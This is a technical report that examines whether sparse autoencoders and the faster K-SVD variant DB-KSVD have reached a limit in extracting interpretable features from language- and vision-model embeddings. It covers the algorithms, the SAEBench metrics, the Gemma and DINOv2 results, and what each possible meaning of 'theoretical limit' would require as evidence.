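# Have sparse dictionary methods reached a limit in extracting features from model embeddings?

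## Embeddings, sparse dictionaries and two ways to learn them

Sparse dictionary learning methods represent each item in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few vectors, chosen from a larger set learned from the same data. Engineers have long used them to compress and clean up images. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied them to the inside of neural networks, especially language models, hoping that each learned vector will stand for one concept a person can name. Most of these researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), itself a small neural network. An older alternative is K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006. In *DB-KSVD* (2026, first posted in May 2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues ran a much faster version of K-SVD on language-model data. They obtained scores close to those of SAEs and suggested that both methods may be near a theoretical limit. Whether they are right depends partly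 on what each algorithm is designed to compute and where it takes shortcuts.

### Embeddings and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that the layers of the network then revise in turn. In this report, an embedding is the vector for a given token at a given layer. Many papers call it an "activation". In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has d = 2304 entries. Vision models produce similar vectors for images.

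The individual entries of an embedding are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation combines two hypotheses (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") as a direction in the space of embeddings. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network has more features than dimensions. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, so the feature directions must overlap a little, and a neuron that overlaps with several of them will respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage,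 Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks on synthetic data and found that they represent extra features this way when the features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs.

A two-dimensional example shows why sparsity matters. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three unit-length directions in a plane at 120° to one another, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the inner products of the embedding with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel and the embedding is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together.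 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that if features are that sparse, one might recover them by finding a set of directions such that every embedding can be rebuilt from just a few of them.

In symbols, the assumption is

y ≈ Dx,

where y is an embedding, D is a dictionary whose m columns are the atoms (one direction each), and x is the sparse code, a list of m coefficients of which at most k are nonzero. The dictionary is wider than the space, m > d. This is a modelling assumption. Bricken and colleagues themselves stay agnostic on whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and on the latter view there may be no true D to recover.

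### One embedding, two codes

Take three atoms in two dimensions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. Consider the embedding y = (2.2, 1.6). One code for it is

y = 1·d₁ + 2·d₃ = (1, 0) + (1.2, 1.6).

Another is

y = 2.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂.

Both codes are exact, use two atoms and have only positive coefficients. (A third code uses d₂ and d₃, with a negative coefficient on d₂.) If the atoms stood for "French", "legal text" and "contract", the two codes would describe the same token differently, and nothing in y favours either. A rule such as "prefer the smaller sum of coefficients" picks the code with d₃, since 3 is less than 3.8, but it would pick that code even if the network had built y from d₁ and d₂.

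This problem arises because there are as many active atoms as dimensions. With k = 2 in two dimensions, any two non-parallel atoms can reconstruct any embedding. With 20 active atoms in 2304 dimensions, most embeddings have no exact sparse code, so finding a good one is informative. How much this helps depends on how close together the atoms lie, a question studied in identifiability theory.

### The learning problem

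In practice neither the codes nor the atoms are known in advance. Given n embeddings as the columns of a matrix Y, the task is to find the dictionary D and the matrix of codes X that solve

minimise ‖Y − DX‖² subject to ‖dⱼ‖ = 1 for every atom and at most k nonzeros in each column of X.

The quantity on the left is the sum of squared errors over all entries of all embeddings. The unit-length condition fixes the scale of each atom, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficients would leave the error unchanged. The limit on nonzeros is essential because, without it, infinitely many pairs (D, X) would fit the data equally well.

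Finding the best code is hard even when the dictionary is known. With 4096 atoms and k = 20, each embedding has about 7 × 10⁵³ possible sets of active atoms. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Learning the dictionary at the same time is also NP-hard.

However, the problem splits into two easier halves. If D is fixed, each embedding becomes a separate coding problem, for which good approximate methods exist. If the pattern of nonzeros in X is fixed, improving the atoms is close to ordinary least squares. An algorithm can therefore alternate between finding codes and improving atoms. K-means clustering does this when it assigns each data point to its nearest centre and then moves the centres. It amounts to dictionary learning in which each sample uses one atom, with a coefficient fixed at one. Alternation can settle on a solution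 that is only locally good. Some proofs show that it reaches the true dictionary, but Valentin and colleagues note that the assumptions behind these proofs typically fail in practice.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE replaces the search for a code with a formula. For an embedding y it computes

x = ReLU(Ey + b), ŷ = Dx + c.

The encoder matrix E has one row per atom. The inner product of that row with y, plus an offset from b, gives the atom a provisional value. ReLU then sets every negative value to zero, which produces most of the zeros in the code. The decoder multiplies each atom by its remaining value, then adds the results and a constant vector c to form the reconstruction ŷ. An atom, its encoder row and its offset together make one latent.

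Training adjusts E, D, b and c by gradient descent on the loss

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of x).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes coefficients towards zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Counting nonzero coefficients would match the original problem better, but a count has no useful gradient. Because the L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain nonzero, their values come out too low. Training can also lower the penalty by making atoms longer and their coefficients smaller. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom.

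The version just described is the ReLU SAE. Most later designs change how the network decides which latents are active. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each embedding. BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch, so each embedding uses k latents on average and a complicated token can use more than a simple one. JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold and passes values above it through unchanged. A Matryoshka SAE divides the dictionary into nested groups and trains each group to rebuild the embedding using only its own atoms, so the smallest group has to hold general features.

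All of these methods are restricted to an encoder that makes a single linear pass. In the earlier example, y = (2.2, 1.6), if the encoder rows were the atoms themselves, the provisional values would be 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6, so all three latents would fire and the reconstruction would badly overshoot. Training can find better rows, such as (1, −0.75) for d₁ and (0, 1.25) for d₃, which return exactly the right values, 1 and 2. But the same row for d₃ returns 1.25 when the embedding is d₂ alone, which is a false positive. A stricter threshold would remove it but would also miss d₃ when d₃ is weakly active. These collisions are milder in high dimensions, where atoms are further apart, and how much they degrade results in practice is an empirical question.

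### Matching pursuit and K-SVD

Matching pursuit finds a code by repeated subtraction. It starts with the whole embedding as the residual r, picks the atom whose inner product with r is largest in absolute value, records that inner product as the atom's coefficient, subtracts the atom's part from r, and repeats until it has used k atoms. On the running example with k = 2:

- The inner products with d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. The algorithm picks d₃ with coefficient 2.6, and the residual is (0.64, −0.48).
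- The inner products are now 0.64, −0.48 and 0. It picks d₁ with coefficient 0.64, and the residual is (0, −0.48).

The next best atom would be d₂, but the algorithm has already picked its limit of two. It has picked the pair in the code 1·d₁ + 2·d₃, but with the wrong coefficients, and about 3% of the squared length of y is left over. A refinement called orthogonal matching pursuit re-fits all the coefficients after every pick and would have returned 1 and 2 exactly. Neither version removes an atom once it has been picked. If the network had built y from d₁ and d₂, both versions would still have wrongly picked d₃ first. Unlike a linear encoder, the procedure subtracts what it has already explained before each new pick, so an atom that merely resembles an active one is less likely to fire alongside it.

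K-SVD (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) alternates a coding step of this kind with a dictionary update, and was designed to work with any pursuit method. Once every sample has a code, the algorithm updates the atoms one at a time. For atom j, it takes the samples whose codes use that atom and subtracts from each the contributions of all the other atoms in its code. The remainders form the columns of a matrix Eⱼ, the part of the data that atom j alone has to account for. The new atom is the leading left singular vector of Eⱼ, which is the unit vector that captures the largest share of the columns' total squared length. The matching singular value and right singular vector give the new coefficients for the same samples.

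For example, suppose two samples have remainders (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the current atom is (1, 0). The best coefficients for this atom are 3 and 1, which leave a squared error of 1 + 9 = 10. The leading singular vector is (0.71, 0.71), which points halfway between the two remainders. Using it as the atom, with a coefficient of about 2.83 for each sample, reduces the squared error to 4.

The calculation excludes samples that did not use the atom, so their coefficients for it stay at zero and the codes remain as sparse as before. The atom update never raises the total error, but the coding step might, because pursuit is approximate. Aharon and colleagues report that updating the coefficients together with the atom speeds up convergence; several earlier methods held the coefficients fixed while changing the dictionary.

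K-SVD also allows negative coefficients, whereas the SAEs described above do not. One K-SVD atom can therefore represent both a direction and its opposite, where such an SAE would need two.

This method takes a lot of computation. Every atom needs its own singular-vector calculation, and each update uses the results of the one before, so the work is hard to divide among processors. According to Valentin and colleagues, earlier implementations had reached only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. Their version removes most of this bottleneck.

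### Why the field chose autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried several classical methods and reported significant problems with overfitting. They gave two reasons for choosing what they called a "weak" algorithm instead.

One reason was scale. They believed that describing a model trained on a large and varied body of text would take a very large number of embeddings, and they trained on 8 billion from a single-layer model. SAEs did scale to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, on which Templeton and colleagues later trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance. But about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

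Their other reason was that they worried iterative methods might be "too strong". Recovering a sparse vector exactly from a compressed one is NP-hard, and the network is certainly not doing that inside its layers. A powerful solver might therefore find features that are mathematically present in an embedding but that the network's later layers cannot read. An SAE encoder closely resembles one of those layers, since it is a linear map followed by a simple threshold, so it should have about the same power to read features as the network has.

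This concern is reasonable, and it matters for any claim about limits: if it is correct, a method that recovers more features does not necessarily reveal more about what the network computes. But the argument is weaker against K-SVD than it first appears, because matching pursuit does not solve the NP-hard problem either; it makes k greedy choices and stops. The concern is also mainly about how one computes the codes, and a researcher could learn a dictionary with a strong method and then compute the codes with a weak encoder. Shi and colleagues note that later work repeated the argument but left open whether it holds empirically.

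### How researchers score a dictionary

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers score dictionaries by indirect measures. Good reconstruction is not sufficient. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the standard suite of tests for SAEs on language models, point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could in theory rebuild every embedding perfectly with one latent each and explain nothing. The comparison between K-SVD and SAEs uses these measures:

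- Variance explained is the share of the embeddings' variation that the reconstruction captures, or one minus the ratio of error variance to data variance, averaged over the d coordinates.
- Loss recovered puts the reconstruction back into the running model and reports how well next-word prediction survives, on a scale where 0 means replacing the embedding with zeros and 1 means leaving it untouched.
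- Sparse probing picks the latent, or the few latents, whose activity differs most between texts with and without a given concept, and reports how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from those alone.
- Autointerpretability has a language model write a description of a latent from examples that activate it, and then scores how well the description predicts which other texts will do so.
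- Absorption measures how far a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over some of its cases, as when a latent for "starts with S" inexplicably misses a few S-words.
- Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that has learned an unwanted cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession, and measures how much its accuracy on the real task improves after the tester sets a small number of latents to zero.
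- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives the local language as French.

SAEBench uses the loss-based measure of reconstruction. The K-SVD work uses variance explained as a check during training and as the reconstruction score for image models. SAEBench also includes an unlearning test and one called targeted probe perturbation, which Valentin and colleagues did not run.

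## The comparison behind the claim: K-SVD against sparse autoencoders

An SAE finds each code with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, although finding the best sparse code is NP-hard. Valentin and colleagues, from Stanford University and the self-driving car company Waymo, wanted to know whether a method that searches more thoroughly for its codes would learn a better dictionary from the same embeddings. K-SVD is such a method, but earlier implementations could not handle this much data, so the researchers first had to make it faster. They posted their results in May 2025 and presented a later version, which adds a second language model and two image models, as a poster at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

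### Making K-SVD fast enough

Double-batch K-SVD, or DB-KSVD, is a version of K-SVD. It still alternates between finding codes and updating atoms, but it changes how the computer carries out each step.

Before each pick, matching pursuit needs the inner product of every atom with the residual. With 4096 atoms in 2304 dimensions, that takes about 9.4 million multiplications, and a code with 20 atoms needs 20 rounds of it. DB-KSVD does this work once per embedding and then keeps the results up to date. When the algorithm subtracts a·dⱼ from the residual r, the inner products change by a known amount:

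Dᵀr_new = Dᵀr_old − a·Dᵀdⱼ.

The vector Dᵀdⱼ is a column of the matrix DᵀD, which is the same for every embedding, so the program computes that matrix once per batch. For the same atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding (2.2, 1.6), the starting inner products are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. The inner products of d₃ with the three atoms are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. After picking d₃ with coefficient 2.6, the program subtracts 1.56, 2.08 and 2.6 from the starting values and gets 0.64, −0.48 and 0. These are the residual's inner products with the atoms, found without computing the residual. Coding an embedding typically takes less than a millisecond.

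The atom updates were harder to speed up because in ordinary K-SVD each one uses the results of the one before. Updating every atom at once from the old values would be easy to divide among processors, but it can harm convergence because two atoms that appear in the same codes may both be adjusted to correct the same error. DB-KSVD instead shuffles the atoms and updates them in batches, with one atom per processor thread. Once all threads finish, it shares the new atoms and coefficients among them before starting the next batch. With 128 threads, 4096 atoms take 32 batches. If all atoms are used about equally often, an embedding with 20 active atoms has on average fewer than one of them in any given batch, so it is fairly rare for two atoms in a batch to be active in the same embedding. The method is not mathematically equivalent to K-SVD, but Valentin and colleagues found that convergence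 did not slow down much.

Each update also needs less work. K-SVD needs only the leading left singular vector of each atom's matrix of remainders E (its error matrix), whereas a full singular value decomposition computes many others. That vector is also the leading eigenvector of EEᵀ, and an iterative method can find it without computing the rest. For the remainders (3, 1) and (1, 3), for example, EEᵀ has 10 on the diagonal and 6 off it. Its leading eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), the same atom that the full decomposition gives. The advantage grows with the amount of data, because E gains columns while EEᵀ stays the same size. With a million embeddings and k = 20, each of 4,096 atoms has an error matrix with about 5,000 columns, while EEᵀ has 2,304 rows and columns. A graphics processor (GPU) can multiply E by Eᵀ.

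Finally, each iteration uses a fresh batch of embeddings instead of the whole dataset. This saves memory, and it speeds up learning even when memory is not a problem, because the algorithm completes more iterations in the same time. The batch still has to be large, typically ten to a hundred times the dimension d. The main experiments used 65,536 embeddings per batch, about 28 times d.

With m = 4096 and k = 20, a full run on 2.6 million embeddings takes about 8 minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from a smaller problem, that ordinary K-SVD would take over 30 days. The speed-up falls from about 10,000 times to nearer 500 at k = 80 with the same dictionary size. One batch then takes 338 seconds instead of 5.5, so forty batches take almost four hours. Valentin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to wider error matrices, because each atom has to account for more data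 when more atoms are active per embedding and the dictionary is small. With 16,384 atoms, a batch at k = 80 takes only 42 seconds.

These timings compare DB-KSVD with older K-SVD, not with SAE training. The precomputed matrix DᵀD also limits the dictionary's width, since it has m² entries. At m = 16,384 it takes about a gigabyte. With 34 million atoms, the size of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, it would have more than 10¹⁵ entries, so the method would need another way to find its codes.

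A faster algorithm does not necessarily find the best dictionary. Valentin and colleagues ran a small test on artificial data from a known dictionary of 1024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 20 active atoms per sample and a little noise. They started the algorithm with part of the true pattern of which samples use which atoms, and varied the fraction of atoms covered. Supplying a quarter of the pattern cut the number of iterations by two thirds. Every run with incomplete knowledge converged to the same reconstruction error, but the run that started from the complete pattern reached a lower one. The other runs had therefore not fully identified the true pattern, even though the data fitted the method's assumptions exactly. Several runs can thus reach the same error when a better solution exists.

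### Results on language models

The main experiment used embeddings from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where d = 2304. Valentin and colleagues ran the model on text from a version of the Pile, a large public collection, with the copyrighted parts removed. They trained on 40 batches, or 2.6 million embeddings, and used each embedding once. They learned dictionaries of 4096 and 16,384 atoms, about 1.8 and 7 times the number of dimensions, with k = 20, 40 and 80. They stopped at 40 batches because variance explained and relative error had levelled off, though both had nearly done so after about 20 batches at every width and sparsity tested.

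For this comparison, they used the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had released with SAEBench for the same layer instead of training their own. SAEBench covers seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka BatchTopK, Gated and P-anneal. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. P-anneal gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it behaves more like a count of active latents.

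Valentin and colleagues present the SAEBench scores as plots, without a table of values, so a reader can compare the methods only roughly. At m = 4096 they describe the results as follows:

- On loss recovered, absorption, spurious correlation removal and RAVEL, DB-KSVD scores higher than the ReLU SAE and is generally competitive with the newer designs.
- On sparse probing the picture is the same, except that the ReLU SAE wins in one instance.
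- On autointerpretability, DB-KSVD falls behind both the ReLU SAE and the newer designs.

Beating the ReLU SAE is a modest achievement, because Karvonen and colleagues had found that other designs outperform it on five of their eight measures and that it is the worst of all at recovering the model's loss. The comparison with the newer SAEs is more interesting. There, Valentin and colleagues use "competitive" to describe a group of points on a plot, without giving a margin within which they would count two scores as equal.

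At m = 16,384 they report similar patterns for loss recovered, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and RAVEL, but DB-KSVD does much better than almost all of the SAEs on absorption. This may be partly because of the SAEs' width. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, and the Matryoshka design was the only one where the decline was small. Whatever the cause, the gap means that most SAEs of this width are not close to the best possible absorption score.

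The later version repeats the test on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, with 4096 atoms. It covers five measures and omits RAVEL, because Valentin and colleagues could not find baseline data for it. They report similar trends and conclude that their findings extend beyond a single model. This support is limited, because Karvonen and colleagues caution that the measures that rely on labelled concepts (sparse probing, absorption and spurious correlation removal) behave quite differently on Pythia-160M, probably because such a small model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. For example, Matryoshka SAEs lose their advantage at removing spurious correlations on this model.

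### Near-duplicate atoms and the Matryoshka version

Valentin and colleagues suspect that DB-KSVD does worse on autointerpretability because its atoms are too similar to one another. To check this, they found each atom's largest inner product with any other atom in the dictionary. At m = 4096, the DB-KSVD dictionaries were more coherent than those of the SAEs, especially at small k, and a noticeable number of atoms pointed in almost exactly the same direction as another atom. Such near-duplicates could plausibly lead to poor descriptions, because the algorithm may use one atom for some French sentences and its near-duplicate for the rest, with no difference between the two groups that a description could capture.

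These figures may slightly understate the problem, because the calculation uses the signed inner product and so does not count pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions. Such a pair can represent two different features in an SAE, but in K-SVD the second atom is redundant.

Matryoshka DB-KSVD borrows the nested structure of Matryoshka SAEs to spread the atoms out. It divides 4096 atoms into groups of 256, 256, 512, 1024 and 2048, and gives each group an equal share of the k active atoms, so each gets four when k = 20. The algorithm fits the first group to the embeddings, subtracts what that group explains, fits the second group to the remainder, and repeats this for the other groups. After training, a single run of matching pursuit over the whole dictionary finds the codes.

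This made the dictionaries much less coherent. At m = 4096, it also improved autointerpretability and absorption but slightly worsened the scores for loss recovered and spurious correlation removal. Valentin and colleagues see similar trends when SAEs adopt the Matryoshka structure and suggest that a more fundamental phenomenon may be involved. The trends match for reconstruction and absorption, but for spurious correlation removal the match depends on width. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents, Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design was the best at this task.

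At m = 16,384, plain DB-KSVD already produced relatively incoherent dictionaries, and the Matryoshka structure brought no significant gain in autointerpretability. This fits the idea that coherence was the problem, since there was less of it to remove. But no experiment changed coherence alone. The Matryoshka structure also changes how general the atoms are and how the algorithm distributes the active ones, and Valentin and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the improvement came from the dictionaries or from easier coding.

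Negative coefficients are another possible explanation. If an atom means one thing when its coefficient is positive and something else when it is negative, it is hard to describe in a phrase, however far it is from its neighbours. Restricting DB-KSVD to positive coefficients would test this.

### Results on image models

Valentin and colleagues reported numerical results for the image experiments, which show clearer differences. They used two sizes of DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without labels: DINOv2-S (d = 384) and DINOv2-B (d = 768). They took one embedding for each of about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1000 classes, and learned dictionaries of 4096 atoms. They compared the results with those of a TopK SAE. Unlike in the language experiments, they used matching pursuit to find the codes for both dictionaries, so that the comparison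 would depend only on the dictionaries.

SAEBench has no equivalent for images, so the image comparison uses three similar measures built for it. Variance explained is the same as before. Sparse probing uses the 1000 ImageNet classes as its concepts, with one latent per class, and averages the accuracy over all of them. For autointerpretability, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) is given the eight images that activate an atom most strongly and writes a description. A separate model then rates how well that description matches each of 100 other images, and the score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the atom's activity.

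| Model | k | Variance explained: DB-KSVD | SAE | Sparse probing: DB-KSVD | SAE | Autointerpretability: DB-KSVD | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 16 | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| DINOv2-S | 32 | 0.875 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.915 | 0.817 | 0.723 |
| DINOv2-S | 64 | 0.942 | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.924 | 0.803 | 0.694 |
| DINOv2-B | 16 | 0.765 | 0.747 | 0.846 | 0.924 | 0.804 | 0.794 |
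| DINOv2-B | 32 | 0.817 | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.932 | 0.802 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2-B | 64 | 0.874 | 0.833 | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

DB-KSVD explains more variance than the SAE in all six settings. The gap is small on DINOv2-B at k = 32 (0.817 against 0.794) and large on DINOv2-S at k = 64 (0.942 against 0.866). Both dictionaries have the same width, k and coding method, so the SAE was not at a limit on this measure.

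The SAE scores higher than DB-KSVD on sparse probing in all six settings. On DINOv2-S at k = 16, a classifier that uses one latent per class is 90.7% accurate with the SAE and 83.3% accurate with DB-KSVD. With five latents per class, accuracy rises to 96.1% and 94.8%. DB-KSVD therefore captures most of the information about the classes but spreads it over several atoms. Someone who wants one atom per concept would prefer the SAE here, despite its worse reconstruction.

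DB-KSVD also scores higher on autointerpretability throughout, the reverse of the result on Gemma at the same width. On DINOv2-B the gap is at most 0.025, and at k = 32 it is only 0.005. The DB-KSVD scores are suspiciously stable, between 0.796 and 0.817 in every setting. Valentin and colleagues inspected the descriptions and found very similar image groups and descriptions at each k. The test covers only the 100 atoms whose activity varies most, and these seem to represent the same few dominant visual features each time.

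The gaps in variance explained and autointerpretability are generally widest on the smaller model, so Valentin and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be less suited to embeddings with few dimensions. The amount of data may also explain the gaps. The SAEs in SAEBench trained on 500 million embeddings, whereas this comparison used only about 1.3 million different images. Having less data may hurt SAEs more than K-SVD because SAEs learn by many small gradient steps.

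Earlier work by the same lead author found a much larger gap. In *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding*, Valentin, Sindhwan and colleagues (2025) applied DB-KSVD to embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They report that it recovered about two thirds of the original signal, against one sixth for an SAE. The two studies used different models and data, so their results are not directly comparable. But the TopK SAEs on DINOv2 explained between about 75% and 87% of the variance, which suggests that the gap on CLIP may be due largely to a weak SAE.

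### What the comparison did not match

On Gemma, DB-KSVD and the SAEs differed in much more than the optimisation method:

| Condition | DB-KSVD | SAEs from SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Training embeddings | 2.6 million | 500 million |
| Training steps | 40 iterations, 65,536 embeddings each | about 244,000 gradient steps, 2,048 embeddings each |
| Coefficients | positive or negative | never negative |
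| How it finds codes at test time | matching pursuit | its own encoder |
| Constant vector in the reconstruction | no | yes |
| Choice of settings | by the method's designers | one shared recipe for all designs |

The most striking difference is that DB-KSVD reached similar scores with about 0.5% as many embeddings as the SAEs. Valentin and colleagues would expect more data to help DB-KSVD little, since the reconstruction measures had stopped improving. But they compare the methods on other measures, and Karvonen and colleagues observed that different measures level off at different points in training. They also found that many SAE scores had made most of their gains by 50 million embeddings but kept rising slowly until the end of training. This suggests that the SAEs were near a plateau, though not necessarily at one.

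K-SVD has an advantage in this comparison because its coefficients can be negative, which lets it use each atom in both directions. A DB-KSVD dictionary of 4096 atoms therefore offers as many directions as an SAE with 8192 latents. In the image experiments, about half of K-SVD's nonzero coefficients were negative, against about 5% for the SAE dictionary under the same coding method. How much the extra directions help depends on whether the opposite of a useful direction is also useful. One could test this by forbidding negative coefficients in K-SVD or by giving the SAE twice as many latents.

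The coding method also favours K-SVD on Gemma, because matching pursuit is less likely than an SAE encoder to activate redundant atoms. A tie could therefore mean that the dictionaries are equally good, or that the DB-KSVD dictionary is worse and the better coding makes up for it. The image experiments use the same coding method for both dictionaries, but the SAE's atoms were not trained for that method.

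The effect of tuning is harder to judge. Karvonen and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and schedule for all designs to make them comparable. This is sensible for their purpose, but it means that no design necessarily had its best settings. Valentin and colleagues, by contrast, chose the number and size of batches for DB-KSVD while watching its performance on this same problem.

It is also unclear how much the scores would vary across training runs with different random seeds. The DINOv2 results don't report this variation. SAEBench has "over 200" SAEs covering 252 combinations of seven designs, three widths, six sparsity levels and two models, so it probably has about one SAE per combination. Without repeated runs, readers cannot tell a small real difference from chance, and some SAEBench measures are already noisy. The comparison also leaves out the suite's widest SAEs,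 with 65,000 latents, where Karvonen and colleagues found the clearest differences between designs. Even different SAE designs are harder to tell apart at the widths Valentin and colleagues tested.

There seems to be no independent replication so far, and few other groups have tried classical methods on language models at this scale. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) considered K-SVD and a related classical method for compressing the keys and values that a language model stores for its attention layers, but judged them often too computationally demanding for such data. Instead, it removed the encoder from an SAE, found the codes with a separate sparse coding procedure, and trained only the dictionary by gradient descent. Its goal was compression, so it does not show whether the atoms are interpretable. The same design would still be useful here because, with matching pursuit, it would differ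 from DB-KSVD mainly in how it updates the atoms and from an SAE mainly in how it finds the codes.

### How the researchers word the claim

The abstracts of both versions make the fairly cautious claim that SAEs do find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem, since a completely different method gives similar results. The idea of a limit appears later, in two slightly different forms. In discussing the SAEBench results, Valentin and colleagues write that the similar performance "may indicate that we are close to the theoretical limits given the problem size". In their conclusion, they write that both methods may approach "the theoretical limits of these metrics". The first wording refers to quantities such as the number of dimensions, atoms and samples, and the second to the scoring system.

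A Stanford AI Lab blog post for a wider audience words the claim a third way, with the phrase "given the problem setup". It keeps "may indicate" but drops an important exception by describing DB-KSVD and its Matryoshka version as competitive on all six measures, whereas the paper excludes autointerpretability. It also reverses two results from the theory. For instance, it says the number of recoverable atoms grows with the square of the number of samples, but in the paper the required number of samples grows with the square of the number of atoms.

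Valentin and colleagues also say in the paper's conclusion that they do not know whether millions of samples are enough to solve the problem or whether it will take more, a qualification the blog post omits. If more samples would produce better dictionaries, the present scores reflect the amount of data in the experiment, not a general limit on what sparse dictionaries can extract.

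## State which limit is claimed and what agreement would show

The three wordings of the claim don't specify what has a limit. It could be reconstruction accuracy, what an SAE's encoder can compute, what any algorithm could identify from the data, what a sparse linear model can describe, or the highest score the benchmark allows. A method can be close to one limit and far from another, and each needs different evidence.

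### What the limit could apply to

For a given set of embeddings, a width m and a sparsity k, the squared error ‖Y − DX‖² has a smallest possible value. Proving that a method is close to this minimum requires showing that no dictionary with the same m and k can do much better. The standard bound for approximating one matrix by another of lower rank doesn't help, because a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can span the whole space, which makes the bound zero. Refuting the claim is easier, because it takes only one dictionary with the same m and k and a clearly lower error on the same data. Valentin and colleagues found such a counterexample for the SAE on DINOv2, where DB-KSVD explained more variance.

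A method could also reach the minimum without finding the right features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats SAEs and their variants as one optimisation problem. It studies features so sparse that they rarely occur together, and approximates the error by summing the errors for each feature alone. This approximate error is zero whenever the network reconstructs each feature correctly on its own, and a network with more latents than features can do that in many ways. For example, it could reconstruct the feature (1, 0) by adding the atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a coefficient of 0.625. The error would be zero, although neither atom points along the feature. Allowing only one active atom would prevent this, but dictionaries for language models usually allow 20 or more.

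A different limit applies to the SAE's encoder. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot return the right code for every sparse input, even when the embedding determines that code. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap. Their proof assumes that there are more features than dimensions, any combination of up to k features can occur (with k at least 2), and the dictionary maps different sparse codes to different embeddings. The encoder computes its m provisional values from only d numbers, so these values cannot vary freely enough to match every possible code.

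More training cannot remove this upper bound. But the theorem does not give the size of the gap, which could be small if only a few combinations of features occur in practice. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), closing the gap takes an encoder that is both expressive enough and trained well enough. An encoder limit cannot be a ceiling that both methods have hit on Gemma, because DB-KSVD finds its codes with matching pursuit rather than a trained encoder.

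Proofs of this kind depend heavily on their assumptions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider SAEs that have no offsets and whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. They conclude that such SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In one example, three directions in a plane at 120° to one another have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. However, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same embedding, so no method could have recovered the original values from it. The SAE's error in this example therefore comes partly from a weakness of the encoder and partly from information missing from the embedding.

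The theory that Valentin and colleagues discuss is mainly about identification, meaning whether any algorithm could recover the dictionary and the codes from n samples. In the Stanford AI Lab blog post, they note that recovery can be impossible for every algorithm. To prove such a limit, one shows that two clearly different dictionaries could have produced the same data, or data too similar to tell apart. A theorem that guarantees recovery under some condition does not prove a limit, because recovery may still be possible when the condition fails. To refute a claimed limit, one could generate n samples from a known dictionary under the stated conditions and recover it. Nobody can run this check on a real language model, because its true dictionary is unknown. The limit also depends on n, so collecting more embeddings might raise it.

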